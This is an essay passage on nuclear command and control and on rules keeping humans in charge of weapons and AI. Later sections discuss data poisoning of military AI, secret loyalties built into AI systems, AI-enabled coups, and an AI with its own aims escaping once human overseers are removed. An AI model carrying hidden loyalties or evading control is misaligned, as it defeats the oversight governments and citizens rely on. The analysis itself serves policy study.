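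The Board concluded that the Pentagon had come to undervalue nuclear work and recommended more senior posts devoted to it. That conclusion suited Welch, who had once commanded SAC. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised a later inquiry, under the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, for turning from fixing the problems to promoting the nuclear mission. But the details of the skipped checks do not depend on either inquiry's views on the importance of nuclear weapons.

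### The clean record and the case for small arsenals

Waltz's side has a good answer to these stories: no nuclear weapon has ever gone off without authorisation. Nobody fired on Cuba in response to the false alarm of 28 October, and someone at Barksdale eventually found the nuclear warheads in the missiles. Near misses are also evidence that a system with several safeguards can survive the failure of some of them.

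The political scientist Jordan Seng argued in *Less is More* (1997) that new nuclear states might find control easier than the superpowers had. A state with a dozen warheads can hide them at a few sites and give them to a small unit whose officers its leaders know personally. If the enemy can't find the weapons, nobody has to fire them quickly, so the leaders have less reason to delegate. Such a state also doesn't need the most advanced locks. Narang (2020) notes that regional powers can use simpler ones, or rules that require several people to act together.

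Sagan accepts part of this and recommends that the United States and Russia become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small arsenals, warheads stored away from missiles, and civilians in charge of them. But he doubts that new nuclear states will remain so careful once they deploy complete weapons. Many of these states are poor, have little warning time because their enemies are neighbouring countries, and keep their programmes so secret that nobody outside can check their safety. United Nations inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought the weapon might have gone off if a bullet hit it.

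Iraq is also evidence against the claim that a dictator will never delegate. According to Sagan, Saddam Hussein gave officers in his security service advance authority to fire 25 missiles with biological warheads, along with 50 chemical warheads, at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. They could conclude this from what they saw or just from losing contact with the capital. On 28 January 1991, American bombers hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington about it. An Iraqi officer who had lost contact with Baghdad might have feared that it was a nuclear attack. Seng's argument therefore seems sound for a state that can hide its weapons and wait, but much weaker for one that expects to lose its capital.

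The record of no unauthorised detonations is weaker evidence than it looks. The nine nuclear-armed states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each arsenal had a 1 in 500 chance of an unauthorised detonation every year, there would still be a 37% chance of no detonation in that time. Yet at that rate, nine states should expect one about every 55 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for no more than about 100 of the 500 years, and outsiders know little about how they manage their weapons. Arceneaux (2021) says in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that there is little detailed research on what shapes command and control systems.

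The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is true for policy, since one nuclear detonation would be a catastrophe, but it doesn't make Sagan's estimate of the risk better than Waltz's. In a passage of *The Limits of Safety* that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan himself writes that the American commands did worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected.

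### Feaver's agency theory

In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) gives an account of when officers do what civilians want. He borrows two terms from economics, treating civilians as the "principal", who needs a job done, and officers as the "agent", who is hired to do it. The principal can't watch everything the agent does. An officer is "working" if he does what the civilians want and "shirking" if he does something else, however much effort he puts into it. The officers who rigged the missiles at Malmstrom were shirking in this sense.

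The officer usually knows more about the job than the politician does. *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether Feaver's theory applies to African states, compares the politician to a car owner who must ask a mechanic which repairs are necessary, even though the mechanic earns more from expensive ones. An officer who dislikes a mission can similarly exaggerate its cost.

Civilians can monitor officers by choosing commanders carefully, relying on journalists and rival services to report problems, sending inspectors, or taking back authority they had delegated. Close monitoring takes money and time, and officers resent it. The greater these burdens, the less intrusive the monitoring is likely to be, according to the summary of the theory in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*.

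Officers then decide whether to comply, partly according to how likely they think they are to be caught and punished. Suppose that skipping a check is worth 1 to a crew and that punishment would cost it 1,000. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 2,000 and half of those caught are punished, the expected punishment is 1,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/2, or 0.25, and the crew skips the check. If inspectors catch 1 in 200, the expected punishment rises to 2.5 and the crew does the check. (These numbers are invented.)

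Feaver's main addition to the economists' version is that punishment isn't automatic. A president may hesitate to punish a popular general. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two generals who defied presidents. Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur for insubordination during the Korean War. Colin Powell helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly and finished his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

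The Air Force punished people after Minot, including commanders who lost their posts for the failures described in DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. But monitoring remained a burden. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that three and a half years later, the Board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units even though it still found serious problems.

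Feaver restricts his theory to countries whose armed forces accept that civilians may punish them, which leaves out any state where the army effectively rules. The theory makes officers sound more calculating than many are. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, say that most senior American officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. At Minot, some airmen misunderstood the rule they were breaking, and Sagan's account of routines explains this better than a calculation about punishment does.

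The habits of each service matter too, and *Principled Agents* (2017) extends agency theory to include them. In 2007 the crews responsible for long-range missile warheads still signed for them at each handover, while bomber crews in the same air force had stopped doing so.

### Breaking a human-control rule without knowing it

Suppose a government sincerely orders its forces to have an officer authorise every strike that a computer recommends. The officers soon receive more recommendations than they can study, so a commander has the software treat each one as approved unless somebody objects within ten seconds. The human has moved from being in the loop to being on it. The crew follows the manual when inspectors visit, and the minister continues to assure other countries, in good faith, that a person authorises every strike.

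This would be harder to discover than the mistake at Minot, where someone could look at a missile and find a warhead. Software could make some monitoring easier, though. If it records every approval, an auditor might notice that one officer approved forty strikes in a minute. But someone has to want that audit, and the service that runs the system may prefer not to know the result.

The argument for a self-enforcing rule depends on states doing what their leaders want. In the earlier example with a 1.1% chance of unordered use, a state kept humans in command only if it was at least 65% sure that its rival would too. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rival's leaders want to keep the rule, and thinks there is a 70% chance that their forces would obey them. It is then only 63% sure (0.9 × 0.7) that the rival will keep humans in command, so it delegates. Better relations between the two leaders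 could only partly solve this, because some of the doubt is about people neither leader can watch.

Foreign inspectors could also tell a government about violations by its own forces, a use of verification that the model left out. This would help even a state that had no wish to cheat. Such an inspector could have checked the Minuteman codes for McNamara. The armed services would probably object, since inspectors might expose their failures as well as their secrets. A government could get much of the same benefit from its own independent inspectors, but their reports would reassure a rival only if the rival trusted them.

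### What survives of Waltz's claim

Waltz was right that governments want to control their nuclear weapons, and that this has practical effects. Kennedy paid for locks on the weapons, and the Air Force removed commanders after the Minot incident. But wanting control only gives leaders a reason to set up checks and act on what they find. It doesn't ensure that a tired crew will do the checks, or that anyone will report a crew that skips them.

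His argument works best for violations that leaders could hardly miss. A computer system that could launch a country's long-range missiles without human approval would be a large project, and senior officials would probably have to approve and fund it. If they were afraid enough of weapons being used without orders, they could refuse. The argument is much weaker when a person remains in the procedure but gradually stops making the decision. That can happen through small changes by many people, without any leader having to approve it.

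## Why a ruler's control may not require human operators

The argument for a self-enforcing rule assumes that a leader who wants control over his forces will also want people to authorise each use of force. A president who trusts his officers controls his forces through them. But a ruler who expects his officers to refuse orders or stage a coup may see them as a threat and prefer weapons that only he can command. He can fear unauthorised use as much as Kennedy did and still want fewer people involved in each use of force.

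The always/never dilemma does not account for insane or criminal orders. It demands that weapons always work when ordered and never be used without an order, so a crew that carries out a criminal order meets both demands, while a crew that refuses fails the first. Some supporters of human control want soldiers in the process precisely because they can refuse, but that is the ability a frightened ruler would most like to remove.

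### How rulers guard against their own armies

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the measures a ruler takes to stop his army from overthrowing him. He can build up rival services that watch each other, so that no general commands enough troops to take the capital alone. Saddam Hussein enlarged Iraq's Republican Guard as a counterweight to the regular army. A ruler can also give the important posts to relatives or members of his sect, and make commanders ask headquarters before they move. The officers Saddam trusted with advance authority over chemical and biological weapons came from his security service.

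These measures make an army worse at fighting, as the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) describes how a ruler who fears a coup demotes or even punishes able officers, restricts exercises, centralises command and keeps units from sharing information. These steps make sense as protection, because a division that has practised moving quickly with its tanks, artillery and radios working together could seize the capital as well as defeat an invader.

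Talmadge finds that rulers who fear coups often limit their officers' skills, even when a dangerous foreign enemy gives them strong reason to build a good army. Her finding contradicts earlier research, which suggested that rulers want skilled officers because an officer who understands military operations also understands how easily a coup can fail.

Talmadge's comparison of North and South Vietnam shows that dictatorship alone doesn't explain this. Neither state was a democracy, but the North promoted on merit and trained realistically, much as the United States and Israel did. The South had weaker political institutions and a more hostile relationship between its leaders and its officers, the two signs she uses to judge the risk of a coup in advance. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had good reason to fear a coup, since his generals overthrew and killed him in 1963.

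The same ruler can also change how he controls his army. Iraq's army fought poorly for much of its war with Iran in the 1980s, but in April 1988 it retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the army's late improvement to a change in which threats Saddam thought most serious, which led him to alter his policies on promotion, training, command and information.

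Talmadge writes about human armies, but her findings suggest why machines would appeal to a ruler who fears a coup. He would fear a battalion skilled enough to find targets at night, but a drone with the same skill would not conspire with other units to overthrow him. If he could rely on such drones, he could recover some of the fighting power he gives up to stay in office. A well-established ruling party with a loyal army has less to gain from them.

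### What a machine offers a suspicious ruler

Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the experiments with automated nuclear threats, made this case in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 2016). As the Bulletin summarised it, a dictator who can't trust his own people in the military can still trust a machine to do his "dirty work". In a 2018 article, Horowitz argued that nearly every kind of government has some reason to want military AI. Democracies can use it to put fewer soldiers at risk, and autocracies, which distrust their own people, can use it to fight wars with fewer humans.

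Heather Roff applied similar reasoning to domestic repression in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She started from the theory that a leader survives by satisfying the supporters who keep him in power. These include police and soldiers, whom he has to reward with pay and status because he needs them to frighten everyone else. Autonomous weapons linked to surveillance systems would not need to be paid and would not defect. A ruler with enough of these weapons could intimidate his supporters as well, instead of buying their loyalty.

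Roff accepted that this might sound like science fiction, since governments consist of people who need some reason to cooperate. She replied that every system of terror so far has depended on human enforcers, so we can't learn from history how one without them would work. That is fair, but it also means we have no direct evidence that the system she describes would work. The robots would still need people to repair, supply and update them, and those people could make their own demands.

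Operating nuclear weapons takes fewer people than running a police state. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could control them. They think this could especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup or interference from its military elite.

It would also change the usual effect of distrust on nuclear command. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, counts domestic threats to the regime among three influences on how long leaders wait before giving soldiers the ability to use nuclear weapons. Even the most distrustful leader must eventually do so. But if missiles launched as soon as the ruler entered his code, he could keep them ready all the time without trusting any crew with that ability. Decapitation would still be a problem, because if an attack killed him,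 the missiles would stay in their silos unless he had given someone else the code or programmed them to fire without him.

The earlier model of two rival states can include this motive. In its middle example, switching to a machine raised the chance of unordered use from 0.1% to 1.1%, so the added expected loss, c, was 10. If the ruler distrusts his officers and thinks the chance with humans is 1.0%, c falls to 1, even though the machine is no safer. That is less than the 2 he saves by delegating against a rival that keeps humans in command, so he automates regardless of what his rival does. If he thought his officers more dangerous than the machine, c would be negative, and he would automate even if the machine were no faster.

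### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991, Soviet officials including the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and declared a state of emergency. They sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August with a force that included Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, but Alpha's officers refused to take part. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, and the coup collapsed.

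Accounts differ over who refused first and whether the plotters ever gave a final order. The officers also had several reasons to refuse, since they could see a large crowd around the building and expected many deaths, and some may have been working out which side would win. Still, the plotters held the senior posts in the army and the KGB but lacked people willing to shoot. They would not have needed such people if they had commanded armed robots that accepted the defence minister's codes.

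Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many others to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this need. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might manage without them. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on military systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a few people could get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

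The ruler in the first case uses the machines to escape the limits on his power, but in the second they may harm him, so a suspicious leader should find the report alarming as well as tempting.

Robots could weaken soldiers' ability to refuse orders long before they replaced soldiers. A reader's comment under Roff's essay on Duck of Minerva imagines riot-control robots that still need human operators. There could be fewer operators than the police they replaced, and they could work unarmed in a handful of buildings where digital records would show exactly what each of them did. A few armed loyalists could then make many operators obey. An inspector would still find a person authorising every use of force, as a human-control rule requires, but an operator with a guard behind his chair is much less able to refuse than an Alpha officer with his own weapon and men.

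### Who controls the software

A machine carries out valid instructions from anyone able to issue them, and the ruler may not be the only person who can. An enemy might hack it. Horowitz and colleagues also describe data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the examples a system learns from so that it learns the wrong thing, and false inputs designed to make it misidentify what it detects. If forces are automated, an officer who wants to overthrow the government might need only the help of the engineer who writes the next update, rather than the support of other commanders as in the past.

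A software fault can also disable many machines at once, whereas human operators are very unlikely to all fail in the same way at the same moment. In 2007, a software fault shut down the navigation, fuel systems and some of the communications of eight American F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line.

Whether units would fail separately or all at once can be decisive for a ruler who fears betrayal. Suppose he has twenty units, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of turning against him, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 18%, but the chance that all twenty do is practically zero. If he replaces them with machines that run the same software, and the engineer in charge of it has a 1 in 100 chance of being disloyal, the chance of any betrayal falls to 1%, but a betrayal would now cost him all twenty units at once.

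Whether a ruler should prefer human operators or software depends on the weapons. He can survive the mutiny of one tank battalion out of twenty, so for tanks he might do better with people. One mutinous nuclear missile crew could start a war that destroys his country, so for missiles software looks better. This weakens the hope that fear will keep humans in nuclear command. Soldiers are less independent of one another than this calculation implies, since mutinies spread. But mutinies usually spread slowly and through conversation, which gives an informer a chance to report them.

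The ruler could try to guard against a coup by his engineers by buying software from two suppliers who check each other's work, putting loyalists in charge of updates, and allowing no changes without his approval. He would then face the problem that Talmadge describes in armies. If he promotes loyal engineers over able ones, he will probably have bad software, but he will have to worry about the able ones if he promotes them. Horowitz expects that even partly autonomous battle-management systems will require new specialists, and that armed forces will have to promote people who understand both AI and military operations. They will also need trained staff to check that the systems are reliable.

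A ruler's existing officers may also not accept being replaced. Horowitz points out that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has been relatively slow to invest in drones. American pilots can defend their profession in budget meetings, but officers in a coup-prone state might stage a coup before the robots arrive, which is the outcome the ruler was trying to prevent.

Some rulers may dislike giving machines so much power. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. The experiments did not involve dictators or weapons, but a ruler who already suspects plots everywhere seems unlikely to trust a program he can't read more than the participants trusted the algorithm.

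An AI capable enough to seize a country poses a further danger. A reader pointed out in a comment under *AI-enabled coups* that someone who used such a system to take power would have to trust it, and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. If the system had aims of its own, he would have removed the people who might have stopped it. A ruler who believed this would want humans between himself and his machines, although he would choose them for their loyalty to him.

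### The Chinese Communist Party and its army

China is the most important case, because it has a large nuclear arsenal, advanced AI and an army that belongs to the ruling party rather than the state. Political commissars share authority with military commanders so that the Party can supervise them. This arrangement failed at least once, in May 1989, when Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Party sent the troops in without him and later imprisoned him. His refusal achieved much less than Alpha's two years later, because other officers were willing to take his place.

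The Party's leaders still have doubts about their officers. In 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the commander and political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, with officers from the navy and the air force. The Chinese military press has also complained for years about the "five incapables", its term for some officers' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Both the leaders' distrust and these complaints are reasons to give machines more tasks.

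Chinese military writers disagree about how much should be left to machines. Chen Hanghui, of the Army Command College in Nanjing, predicted in 2016 that war would reach a "singularity" at which people could no longer keep up and would have to leave most decisions to machines. Others emphasise that people must direct the machines. They can appeal to Mao Zedong, who wrote in 1938 that weapons matter in war but people are the decisive factor.

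That disagreement is mainly about how to win wars, and either position could be compatible with tight Party control. A machine needs no commissar to watch for disloyalty, and it would not have refused to enter Beijing. But while a commissar can question an officer and read his file, he has no comparable way to find out what a complicated AI system will do, and few commissars could check the work of the engineers who built it. A party that insists on absolute control of its army might reasonably see AI either as a better soldier or as a new centre of power inside the army.

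China's white paper justifies human control as a way to prevent unauthorised actions. This justification fits a party that wants no officer or machine to act without its permission. It gives much less reassurance that a lieutenant would decide for himself before a weapon fired, because the Party would still prevent unauthorised actions if he only confirmed an order from Beijing.

### Which rules the ruler's fear supports

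A ruler who fears his own forces has good reason to keep the largest decisions for himself. He would readily accept a rule that only the head of government may order the use of nuclear weapons, because he already wants that power and the rule denies it to his generals. He would probably also accept a rule against machines that start a war without orders, since such a machine would take over his most important power. A rival could put some trust in both rules without inspections, unless the ruler fears a decapitation strike so much that he wants retaliation to continue after his death.

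A ruler who distrusts his junior officers has little reason to require that a person judge each target, because that rule would give those officers thousands of decisions. He might still keep people in that role because the machines make too many mistakes, but that reason will weaken as the machines improve.

Stanislav Petrov's response to the false alarm of 1983 shows what could be lost without human operators. Horowitz and colleagues report that the warning system gave its warning the highest level of confidence, while Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even. No one had ordered him to launch anything, but he used his own judgement about what to tell his superiors. A ruler who worried mostly about accidental war would want someone like Petrov on duty, but one who worried mostly about disloyalty might prefer a system that sent every warning straight to him, so that no officer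 could decide what to pass on.

The same fear would lead a ruler to break a rule that soldiers must be able to refuse unlawful orders. He keeps the first two rules to make sure that force is used when he orders it and at no other time, and he would break this one for the same reason. A treaty that required only "human control" would let him do this openly, because he is human. He could reserve every decision to go to war for himself, automate everything below him, and truthfully tell other governments that a person was in command.

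## Nuclear restraint adopted without inspection

A government that fears unauthorized use of its own nuclear weapons should also fear unauthorized use of its rival's. A missile fired by a rebellious Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders. This fear helped lead the United States to act twice without asking for inspections. In the 1960s it told the Soviet Union about the coded locks on its weapons, and in 1991 the two countries promised to withdraw thousands of warheads and trusted each other to do so.

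### Telling a rival about locks

In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the programme in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He wanted Soviet officials to hear about it and consider doing the same. The speech didn't reveal how the circuits worked, but Soviet engineers could design their own once they knew that the Americans thought such a device practical and worth the money.

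The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its long-range missiles and many other weapons. Its leaders distrusted their officers enough to want locks anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the speech contributed.

Better locks on a rival's weapons don't always make a state safer, because the rival may respond by taking other risks. If locks halve the chance that any one weapon is used without an order, but the rival's leaders then feel safe enough to take twice as many weapons out of storage, the total risk stays about the same. American commanders valued PALs partly because locked weapons were easier to disperse in a crisis, and Soviet commanders could have reasoned the same way.

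In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The agreement did not provide for inspections. It may be the closest Cold War precedent for an unverified human-control rule, but it required very little. When the United States signed it, its submarines had no PALs and, if Blair is right, its Minuteman crews had their unlock code in front of them. The United States could keep its promise without changing either arrangement.

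### Gifts that a recipient may not want

Sharing a PAL is much harder than sharing the idea behind it. The device has to fit the wiring of a particular warhead, so either the giver learns how the recipient's weapon works or the recipient learns a good deal about the giver's.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of Pakistan's warheads, perhaps with help from inside the army. The *New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help guard them. The money paid for training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to detect nuclear material. Many government experts also wanted to offer PALs, but others feared that this would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and the administration decided that the law forbade sharing them. The Non-Proliferation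 Treaty, which Pakistan had never joined, counts it as a state without nuclear weapons and forbids the United States to help such states acquire them.

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, since a lock is meant to stop a weapon from working and only its designer knows everything that will trigger it. Pakistan also feared that the United States might try to seize its arsenal, so it was reluctant to show where or how it would use even the ordinary equipment. Its officials say that Pakistani engineers have since built their own coded locks, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

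The *Times* also reported that the Clinton administration had refused to share PALs with China in the early 1990s, again for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The two countries' nuclear scientists did work together on other things. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power, safety and security, and "eager to learn", in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Contacts between the weapons laboratories collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

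The two governments later turned to a safer subject, protecting nuclear material from theft, and in 2016 opened a training centre for it outside Beijing. By July 2026, strategic competition had derailed official cooperation even on this, according to NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries still meet at the centre.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case as a model for making a rival's AI safer. It recommends building contacts between experts early, because later cooperation may depend on them. It also warns that technical help could make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer, and suggests sticking to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. This is sensible advice for the country giving help, but it would do little to reassure either side about the other's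 weapons, because a government can attend every meeting on risk management and ignore what it hears.

The record of sharing therefore gives only limited support to the self-enforcing argument. American officials clearly thought that a rival's loss of control would hurt them. But in the Chinese and Pakistani cases they worried less about this danger than about losing their own secrets, and Pakistan seems to have feared foreign interference more than it valued American help with control.

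### The August coup and the Soviet arsenal

The officials who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 also cut him off from his nuclear forces. Three briefcases linked the Soviet leadership to the General Staff, which sent launch orders. Gorbachev had one, and the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had the others. When the plotters cut the telephone lines to Gorbachev's holiday home, the officers who carried his briefcase also lost contact, and the next day they flew back to Moscow with it. For about three days the president could neither order a launch nor forbid one, while the defence minister, one of the plotters, still had his own briefcase.

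Later accounts say that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. Coded locks offered little protection against plotters at the top of the chain of command, so if these accounts are right, the safeguard in August was the three commanders' readiness to disobey. The rocket forces also brought mobile missiles back to their garrisons, where they were easier to watch and less likely to alarm the Americans.

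The coup collapsed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up. Its many thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, were spread over most of its fifteen republics. Some were artillery shells that would fit in the back of a truck, and the older types had weak locks or none. The Soviet army was worried too, and before any American president asked, it had begun moving warheads out of the Caucasus and the Baltic republics, where there was violence or open revolt against Moscow.

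### Two speeches and a third

NTI says the coup attempt convinced President George H. W. Bush that instability in the Soviet Union was a serious threat. On 27 September 1991 he announced on television the first of what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. He said what the United States would do and asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind. Gorbachev did so on 5 October. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in December, confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises on 29 January 1992.

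| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all, along with nuclear mines | Stop production |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft based on land | Remove all, destroy many, store the rest | Remove all, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
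| Anti-aircraft missile warheads | None in service | Move to central stores, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Bombs and missiles for short-range aircraft | Keep | Store, if the United States does too | Destroy half |

The American promise to destroy land-based weapons covered about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for the short-range Lance missile. In a November 1991 paper reproduced by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated that carrying out Gorbachev's promises would destroy almost 75 percent of the Soviet tactical stockpile. The CIA doubted that he could do this and expected him to ask for American help.

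Bush also took the bombers and 450 Minuteman missiles off alert. Bomber crews no longer waited beside armed aircraft. Gorbachev responded by taking Soviet bombers and 503 missiles off alert.

Neither Bush nor Gorbachev asked for inspectors. Their countries had just spent nine years negotiating START, a treaty on long-range weapons that required detailed inspections, and the Soviet government fell less than three months after Bush spoke. Without a treaty to negotiate, both sides could start at once. National Security Archive (2016) calls the result "real disarmament at lightning speed" and notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

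Bush also proposed talks on how to protect warheads and improve command systems against accidental or unauthorised use. In December Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping the Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons. Some of the money later went towards safer railway wagons and containers for moving warheads. A country that wanted its rival to keep control of its weapons could evidently pay to help, at least once the rival was poor enough to accept.

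### What happened to the warheads

Bush announced in July 1992 that the United States had finished withdrawing its tactical nuclear weapons from ships and its land-based ones from abroad. It dismantled its last nuclear artillery shells in 2003. The nuclear cruise missiles for ships and submarines took longer to retire. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that civilians in the defence secretary's office insisted on storing a significant portion of the warheads, and that the government did not decide to retire them until its 2010 nuclear policy review.

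On the Soviet side, the military had moved the tactical warheads from the other republics to Russia by May 1992. This was the most valuable part of the bargain because it left one government in control of weapons that might otherwise have ended up in several new states.

Outsiders know much less about what Russia did with the warheads after that, and they still cannot say with confidence whether it kept every promise. Moscow never said how many warheads it had in 1991, so outsiders could not check its promises to destroy a third or a half of them. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully kept its commitments. The doubts were mainly about warheads for the army's ground-launched weapons, which Russia had promised to eliminate. But Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes a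 later State Department report, covering 2021, as finding Russia in compliance. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) still had a section on the initiatives, but the 2025 edition has none.

### Restraint stopped where the weapons were still useful

The initiatives are weaker evidence for the self-enforcing argument than they seem, because many of the weapons had become less useful or were a burden to keep. A Lance missile could fly about 130 kilometres. By 1991 most of the targets it could reach from western Germany were in eastern Germany, which had joined NATO the year before, or in Poland and Czechoslovakia, whose alliance with Moscow had just dissolved. NTI says that a study for General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended eliminating nuclear artillery because the shells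 were expensive and prone to trouble, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Nuclear weapons on ships needed special guards and training, and New Zealand had closed its ports to ships that might be carrying them.

The Joint Chiefs had resisted locks on American weapons in 1962, but this time the main opposition came from civilians. Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's policy chief, and his staff strongly opposed the recommendation on artillery. Some of the officers who would have had to fire these weapons were glad to be rid of them.

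Bush kept the bombs for short-range aircraft. These bombs could still reach Russia, and several NATO allies wanted them in Europe. Gorbachev offered to put such weapons in storage if the United States did the same, but Bush did not accept. The 450 Minuteman missiles that came off alert were already due for retirement under START. In the earlier model, g is the gain from keeping a weapon ready. It was close to zero for most of what the two presidents gave up, and they gave up less where it was larger.

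The two states had also stopped behaving like close rivals, and both sides' restraint weakened when the rivalry returned. Russia relied more on nuclear weapons as its army decayed in the 1990s, and in 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise not to use them first. In 2023 Congress required the US Navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, the kind of weapon that Bush had removed from them. The initiatives were never a treaty, so neither decision violated one.

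The two governments also feared different things. The self-enforcing argument starts from a leader's fear of losing control of his own weapons. Bush mainly feared that Gorbachev would lose control of Soviet weapons, and he gave up American ones partly to get Soviet ones withdrawn. Sokov and Potter say that Moscow's reasons closely matched Washington's, but the Soviet government feared losing control of its own weapons and had started moving warheads before Bush's offer. Its actions therefore support the argument better than Bush's do. They show that a government badly frightened of losing control of its weapons will pull them back without waiting for a verified treaty, at least when it no longer expects to need them soon.

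Withdrawing nuclear weapons leaves traces that a rival can observe, but breaking a human-control rule might not. An artillery unit can no longer fire a nuclear shell once it has been taken away. The guards leave, the training stops, and trains carry heavy containers to known depots. Even a hidden warhead gives off radiation. In July 1989, American scientists with a portable detector detected a nuclear warhead inside a missile tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. Neither government could confirm from such traces that the other had destroyed a particular warhead, but each could notice if the other's ships and artillery units began to train with nuclear weapons again. A government that let a program approve launches could leave the missiles, guards and trains where they were, so its rival would have no such traces to watch for.

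## Pledges to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them, but none has offered its rivals a way to check. The Arms Control Association's survey of these pledges, last reviewed in July 2026, lists none from North Korea or from Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

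According to the argument for a self-enforcing rule, governments that all fear losing control will adopt the same rule without asking for an inspector. These pledges appear to fit that prediction, but a government gives up nothing by promising not to do something it never wanted to do, so the exact wording matters.

### What each government promised

Britain, France and the United States made one of the broadest pledges in a joint paper for the August 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On a plain reading, the pledge covers much more than the launch order, because warning a president of an attack informs his decision. But Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence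 and Nuclear Command and Control* that the paper never mentions AI and presents the promise as long-standing policy. He adds that the State Department put almost the same wording into a draft declaration on military AI. The published version left out nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is narrower, as it leaves out everything that happens before the decision.

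In section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A system that launched unless an officer objected would seem to break that principle, because it could launch a missile without anyone acting.

China's November 2025 white paper covers "all relevant weapons systems", a category far broader than nuclear missiles, but doesn't say which decisions people must make. Several governments made or repeated pledges in 2026.

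| Government | Date | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | The weapons, through "human political control" at all times |
| Britain, France, United States | August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
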